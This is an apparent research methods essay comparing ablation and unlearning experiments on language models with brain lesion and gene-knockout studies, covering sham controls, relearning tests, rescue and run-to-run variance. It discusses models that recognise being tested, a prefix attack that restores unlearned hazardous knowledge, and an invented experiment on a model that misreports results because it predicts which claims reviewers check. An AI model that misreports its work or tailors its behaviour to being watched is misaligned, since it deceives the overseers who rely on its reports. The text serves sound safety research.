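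| Case | What went missing | How suddenly | Chance to adapt | Assumption in trouble | What exposed the problem or helped to resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with brain injuries | Brain tissue | At once | Usually long before testing | Selectivity | A patient with the opposite loss |
| Rats and finches | Activity in one brain area | Within minutes or hours | Very little | Selectivity, because connected areas also failed | Destroying the same area |
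| Zebrafish | A working gene | From the start of life | Throughout development | No compensation | Knocking the gene down in fish that already lacked it |
| Type-hint model and RogueQwen | Remarks about being tested | Over about 500 training pairs | During the training | Removal of the underlying recognition, and selectivity | Behavior in ordinary use, and with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-2 Small | Name mover heads | Within one run | Only with existing parts | No compensation | Keeping the backup heads from responding |
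| Unlearned models | Hazardous knowledge | Over the course of training | During the training | Removal | Brief retraining |
| Filtered models | Documents on one subject | Never present | Throughout training | The altered model as a guide to the original | A 7-point gap on an unrelated test |
| Steered Claude models and GLM-5 | The sense of being tested | Within one run | Only with existing parts | Selectivity | A vector about a bookshelf |

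Selectivity was a problem in four of the eight cases, in brains as well as in models. Doubt about whether the removal worked is more common with models, because nobody can look at a model's weights and see that a skill is gone. Biologists can examine damaged tissue or sequence a mutated gene, although they sometimes find that light meant to silence an area only reduced its activity, or that the gene still partly works.

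### How far the biological comparison holds

| Biological intervention | Closest intervention on a model | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing a brain area with a drug or light | Run-time ablation or steering | The rest of the system has no time to learn a substitute | Brains readjust, while a model with fixed weights does not |
| Destroying a brain area in an adult | Deleting components, then training further | Other parts can take over | Researchers decide what the model practices afterward |
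| Knocking out a gene for life | Leaving material out of the training data | The system develops without it | Filters remove much more than their target |
| None of the cases above | Unlearning | | The model adapts while the removal is under way |

A system that has no time to learn can still compensate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced the hippocampal neurons that had been active in a particular place. Other neurons, previously quiet, immediately became active and formed an alternative map of the place. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also responded immediately to a deletion.

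Sudden silencing and run-time ablation differ more in what happens next. The finches recovered as HVC's neurons readjusted, which suggested that Nif had been permissive. A model with fixed weights won't recover, however long the ablation lasts. Researchers could briefly train the ablated model on ordinary text that involves neither the skill nor the target behavior, much as Cloud's group repaired the damage from deleting part of a network. If the behavior came back but the skill did not, the deleted part had probably been permissive, though another part might have taken over its role.

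Leaving out training data is more like deleting the whole egfl7 gene than like the four-letter mutation, because it leaves nothing like faulty mRNA to set off a response. But a filtered model can still get the missing facts from elsewhere. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in fish. A mutant embryo can develop normally for a while on mRNA its mother put in the egg, and a morpholino blocks that mRNA too. For a model, the outside source might be a search tool or a document in the prompt, so researchers should control both during the test.

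Unlearning is hard to interpret because the model adapts while training is still removing the skill. But researchers can save a copy of the model every few training steps and test each one later, whereas neurologists can't go back and test a patient at each stage of an injury. If the target behavior falls along with the skill and later returns while the skill stays low, the model has probably compensated.

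The most useful difference between models and animals is that researchers can copy a model, damage one copy, give both the same tasks, and start again from the original as often as they like. Each model can therefore serve as its own control. Testing also leaves a model unchanged as long as its weights stay fixed, whereas animals learn from their tests. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the resulting dilemma. If researchers reward correct answers while a brain area is silenced, they may teach the animal a workaround. If they don't, an animal that notices the silencing may change its strategy.

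In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), Yang and colleagues describe removal in a model as "exact, verifiable, and reproducible". That is true when the model's design leaves out a part, as in the case they studied, but not when researchers try to train away a skill.

### Checking what the training removed

Results from unlearned models show why an experiment needs a relearning test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Łucki and colleagues. After unlearning, a model answered 29.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly. Training it on five examples from the material it was supposed to retain raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

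But a relearning test can also teach the model something new. Feng's group trained Phi-1.5, which predates the test material, on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model's accuracy also improved on held-out questions, probably because the questions shared patterns that gave away some answers. Researchers could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge unless they give a filtered model the same training.

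Even a prompt can add information. One attack on unlearned models puts 100 optimized tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, this prefix can hold 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Storing the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions would take about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix might contain the answers, but the attackers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how it could have acquired most of them. More convincingly, the group trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, optimized a prefix on that model, and found that the same prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They therefore recommend limiting and reporting how much information a test adds.

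The format of the test also affects the result. Given an attack prefix, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. By contrast, Pal (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice scores often make unlearning look more successful than it was. Researchers should therefore test the skill in several formats, including the one in which the target behavior would use it. They also need more than one kind of relearning test, because Pal found that retraining on related material and fine-tuning on unrelated material exposed different weaknesses.

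The test must also require the skill. Animals without auditory cortex have great difficulty distinguishing rising from falling tones when both cover the same frequencies. They have only mild difficulty when the ranges partly differ, because they can use the starting pitch to tell the tones apart. Similarly, a model may pass a biology test by choosing the longest option.

Researchers also need to measure what else the training changed. A general benchmark is not enough, because Tang and Khanna's models kept their general-knowledge scores but stopped keeping secrets. The best additional tests cover abilities that the target behavior might need, such as long reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Researchers should also count unfinished answers, because failing to write a report can make a model look more honest than it is.

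### Sham training, dose and rescue

Even a lesion in an irrelevant place can change behavior. *Undirected singing rate as a non-invasive tool for welfare monitoring* reports that finches with lesions outside the main song areas sang 54% as much as usual the day after surgery and 91% as much ten days after. The finches in Otchy's experiment did not sing for two days after losing Nif, and the surgery itself may be part of the reason.

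Different shams rule out different explanations. In *A subcortical circuit linking the cerebellum to the basal ganglia*, the sham birds had the same surgery as the others, including an electrode in the brain, but received no current. This controls for the operation but not for losing brain tissue. Stainier and colleagues make a similar distinction for zebrafish, where injecting an irrelevant morpholino controls for developmental delay but does not show that the real morpholino affects only its target.

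Training a model in the same way on the same kind of text, without removing anything, is the equivalent of the surgery without current. Removing an irrelevant skill is a stronger control, but researchers need to check that the skill is irrelevant, since the bookshelf vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being tested. The two ablated models should be similar in how much training they receive, what share of its target skill each loses, and how much their performance on unrelated text changes. Matching all three may be impossible, in which case researchers should report the differences.

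Researchers should also check in advance whether the controls could give a clear answer. Luo and colleagues first planned to compare their steering vector with 100 control vectors of each of three kinds. After correcting for three comparisons, the lowest p-value they could have reported was 3/101, or about 3%, so even a perfect result would have missed their 1% threshold. They needed at least 299 controls of each kind.

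Varying the dose can reveal effects that a single comparison hides, as Ahmad's group found with self-repair. In unlearning, researchers can test copies of the model saved at different stages or, if the changes are in an adapter, scale the adapter up and down. If the skill contributes to the target behavior, the behavior should usually weaken as the skill does, and by more than it does in a sham that disturbs the model equally. The behavior may also drop suddenly because of the threshold effect described in the first section. The right doses differ between models. Roll and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms after damage than their base versions.

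A rescue should restore only the skill, for example by supplying the missing facts in a prompt or by training on examples that don't contain the target behavior. Removing the adapter would reverse the ablation's side effects along with the intended change. For a run-time ablation, Barez and colleagues describe copying a component's activation from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it.

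The rescue needs its own sham control, as the models with artificial aphasia showed. The emilin experiment shows that even a controlled rescue is not conclusive.

### A second method, a second skill and more training runs

Controls can share the flaws of the method they are meant to check. Zebrafish researchers had guidelines for morpholinos from 2008, including rescue experiments. Stainier and colleagues report that even studies that carefully followed these guidelines found defects that were often more severe than those in mutants. Researchers discovered this only by using a different method, editing the gene.

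A second method should therefore have different weaknesses. Unlearning gives a model time to adapt, while steering is sudden but may disturb unrelated processing. If both reduce the target behavior compared with their own shams, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of either method. If they disagree, researchers can apply the sudden method to a model that has already lost the skill. Rossi's group ran the equivalent test in fish. *Zebrafish Models of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* explains that current guidelines accept compensation as an explanation only if the knockdown's effect disappears in the mutant. Researchers who get a null result should not assume that compensation hid an effect.

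A second skill and a second behavior make a double dissociation possible. If researchers never train the model on either behavior, a crossed pattern can't come directly from the training, as it could in Das and Roy's experiment. The two skills should also overlap as little as possible, unlike the Broca and Wernicke lesions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, which shared many heads.

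The order of a model's earlier training can also change the effects of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) taught models the same four sets of material in different orders, then applied the same unlearning to the set that had taught them to refuse unsafe requests. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the unlearning method NPO lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 3.4 if the model had learned them third, but by only 0.7 if it had learned them last. The side effects on mathematics differed by more than 20% across models and orders.

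Yu's group also proved that such differences can grow exponentially in a simple linear model. In the directions that the forget set affects, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the difference between two such models by a factor greater than 1. If that factor is 1.05, the difference grows more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Two models with the same training data therefore cannot both end up close to one retrain reference. The proof covers only gradient ascent on the forget set, and many practical methods also use a retain set, but the result is still a good reason to repeat an experiment on models with different histories.

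A broader version of this check is to test several model families. In Roll's experiments, the overall difference between the effects of damaging attention and damaging feed-forward components had the same direction in all five small models, which came from three families. A result from only one model could have been peculiar to that model.

### An invented experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, a model analyzes data and reports its findings, but misreports results in 40% of tasks. Researchers suspect that it does this partly because it can predict which claims a reviewer will check. They train one copy to lose this skill. As a sham control, they train another to lose an equally large body of knowledge about chess. They then restore the skill in the first copy, using examples that contain no reports. They test each version on 400 tasks.

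| Version | Misreported results | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 of 400 | 40% |
| After the targeted removal | 48 of 400 | 12% |
| After sham training | 132 of 400 | 33% |
| After rescue | 148 of 400 | 37% |

The removal lowered misreporting by 28 points, but the sham lowered it by 7, so the effect specific to the removal is 33 − 12 = 21 points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.33 × 0.67/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/400) ≈ 0.029,

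or 2.9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 27 points.

This interval accounts for chance in which 400 tasks the researchers used, but not for chance in the training. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the examples, would produce different models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, changing nothing else. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same test. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores for similarly trained copies of a Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Both results suggest that a standard deviation of around 4 points between runs is realistic.

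Let τ be that standard deviation and k the number of training runs per version. The standard error then becomes

√(2.9² + 2τ²/k).

With τ = 4 and one run each, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the interval widens to about 9 to 33. If τ were above about 7.3, the interval would include zero. With τ = 4, adding tasks would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 11 points. Training each version five times and giving each copy 80 tasks would help much more. The total number of tasks would stay the same, but the interval would narrow to about 12 to 30, even after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating τ from so few runs.

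Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. Using a standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per version to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably, and about 40 for a 3.2-point difference. Their estimate is rough because it rests on three runs, one of which was much worse than the others. If training occasionally goes badly wrong, a single removal or sham run could easily be the bad one.

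The rescued copy's misreporting rate of 37% is better compared with the sham's 33% than with the original model's 40%. If the training also did general damage that the rescue did not repair, full recovery of the skill should bring misreporting back only to about 33%. The 4-point difference is within the sampling error. The researchers should also train the depleted copy on unrelated examples. If that also raised misreporting to 37%, the return of the skill would not explain the increase.

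Missing reports could change the result too. Suppose the depleted copy wrote no report in 10% of its tasks, while the sham copy always wrote one. If every missing report would have been false, the depleted copy's rate of false reports would be 22% instead of 12%, and the effect would shrink to 11 percentage points.

### What each result permits

Joshi and colleagues' guidance on interpretability can help with wording the conclusion. They distinguish correlations, the average effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. The invented experiment supports a claim about average effects, but it does not show that a particular false report would have been accurate if the model had lacked the skill. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified.

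In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, explain how the method supports it, list the assumptions, test or challenge them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were wrong. Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in 10 papers or in a further sample of 30. The larger sample is weak evidence because the reviewers saw only abstracts and basic details, but the proposal doesn't depend on how common the problem is. In the invented experiment, the researchers would have to say, for example, what they would conclude if a relearning test showed that the skill had survived.

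| Result | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior falls, but there is no sham | The intervention reduced the behavior on these tasks | Whether losing the skill was the reason |
| The behavior falls as much after the sham | This kind of training reduces the behavior | Whether the skill also contributes |
| The behavior falls more after the removal than after the sham, across several runs | Something specific to this removal reduces the behavior | Whether it was the skill or a side effect of removing it |
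| The same, and the behavior returns after a controlled rescue | The skill probably contributes to the behavior in this model | Whether it motivates the behavior or only enables it, and whether other models are similar |
| Nothing changes, and the skill returns quickly in a relearning test | The behavior survived this training | Whether the skill contributes |
| Nothing changes, the skill appears to be gone, and there is evidence of compensation | The altered model can produce the behavior without the skill | How much the original relied on it |
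| Nothing changes, the skill appears to be gone, and a sensitive search finds no compensation | The skill is probably unnecessary, and any large contribution is unlikely | Small contributions, a spread-out substitute, and the skill's role in earlier training |
| The behavior never develops without the data, but survives removal from a finished model | The data helped the behavior develop, and the finished model can do without the skill | Whether the finished model normally uses it |
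| Two skills and two behaviors show a crossed double dissociation | The behaviors do not depend on just one shared resource | Whether each has a separate mechanism |

Researchers also need to report a confidence interval for a null result. If misreporting fell to 32% after the removal and 33% after the sham, with five runs of 80 tasks each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −9 to 11 points. The skill could therefore still be responsible for a quarter of the original model's misreporting. Researchers could show that the experiment was able to detect an effect by including a model organism trained to depend on the skill.

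To look for compensation, researchers can delete the suspected substitute from both the original and the altered model, as in the test for rerouting described earlier. They should also delete other components that matter about equally in the original, in case the altered model is more fragile overall.

### Which controls to keep

Some of these controls are far more expensive than others. Tice's group trained several smaller models from scratch at about $35,000 each, so *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) is too sweeping when it calls retraining a modern language model computationally infeasible as a way to check unlearning. But few researchers could retrain a leading model. Researchers could instead train small matched models and use unlearning on the large one. The small models would be an imperfect guide, because self-repair, for example, varied with size in the Pythia models.

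Measuring unrelated skills, counting unfinished answers and testing saved copies at several doses require no further training. A relearning test may take only a hundred training steps. Researchers should keep all of these even on a small budget, since a failed removal or a badly damaged model would make the controls that need more compute pointless.

The sham should come next, even though it roughly doubles the cost of training. In the invented experiment, a quarter of the apparent effect disappeared when the removal was compared with a sham. After that, repeating the removal and the sham is usually a better use of money than running many different controls once each. With money for ten runs, for example, researchers might use four for the removal, four for the sham, and two for rescuing depleted copies. Two rescues would give only a rough indication, but they could show whether a larger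 rescue experiment was worthwhile.

How researchers spend the remaining money should depend on the result. If misreporting falls, a controlled rescue or a second removal method is most useful, because the main rival explanation is a side effect. If it doesn't fall, a stricter relearning test and a search for compensation should come first. Researchers should write down these choices before they see any results, so that they don't stop as soon as a control produces the result they expected. A double dissociation can usually wait, because it requires a second skill with its own removal and relearning test. It is worth funding when the main rival explanation is that both behaviors depend on the same general ability.
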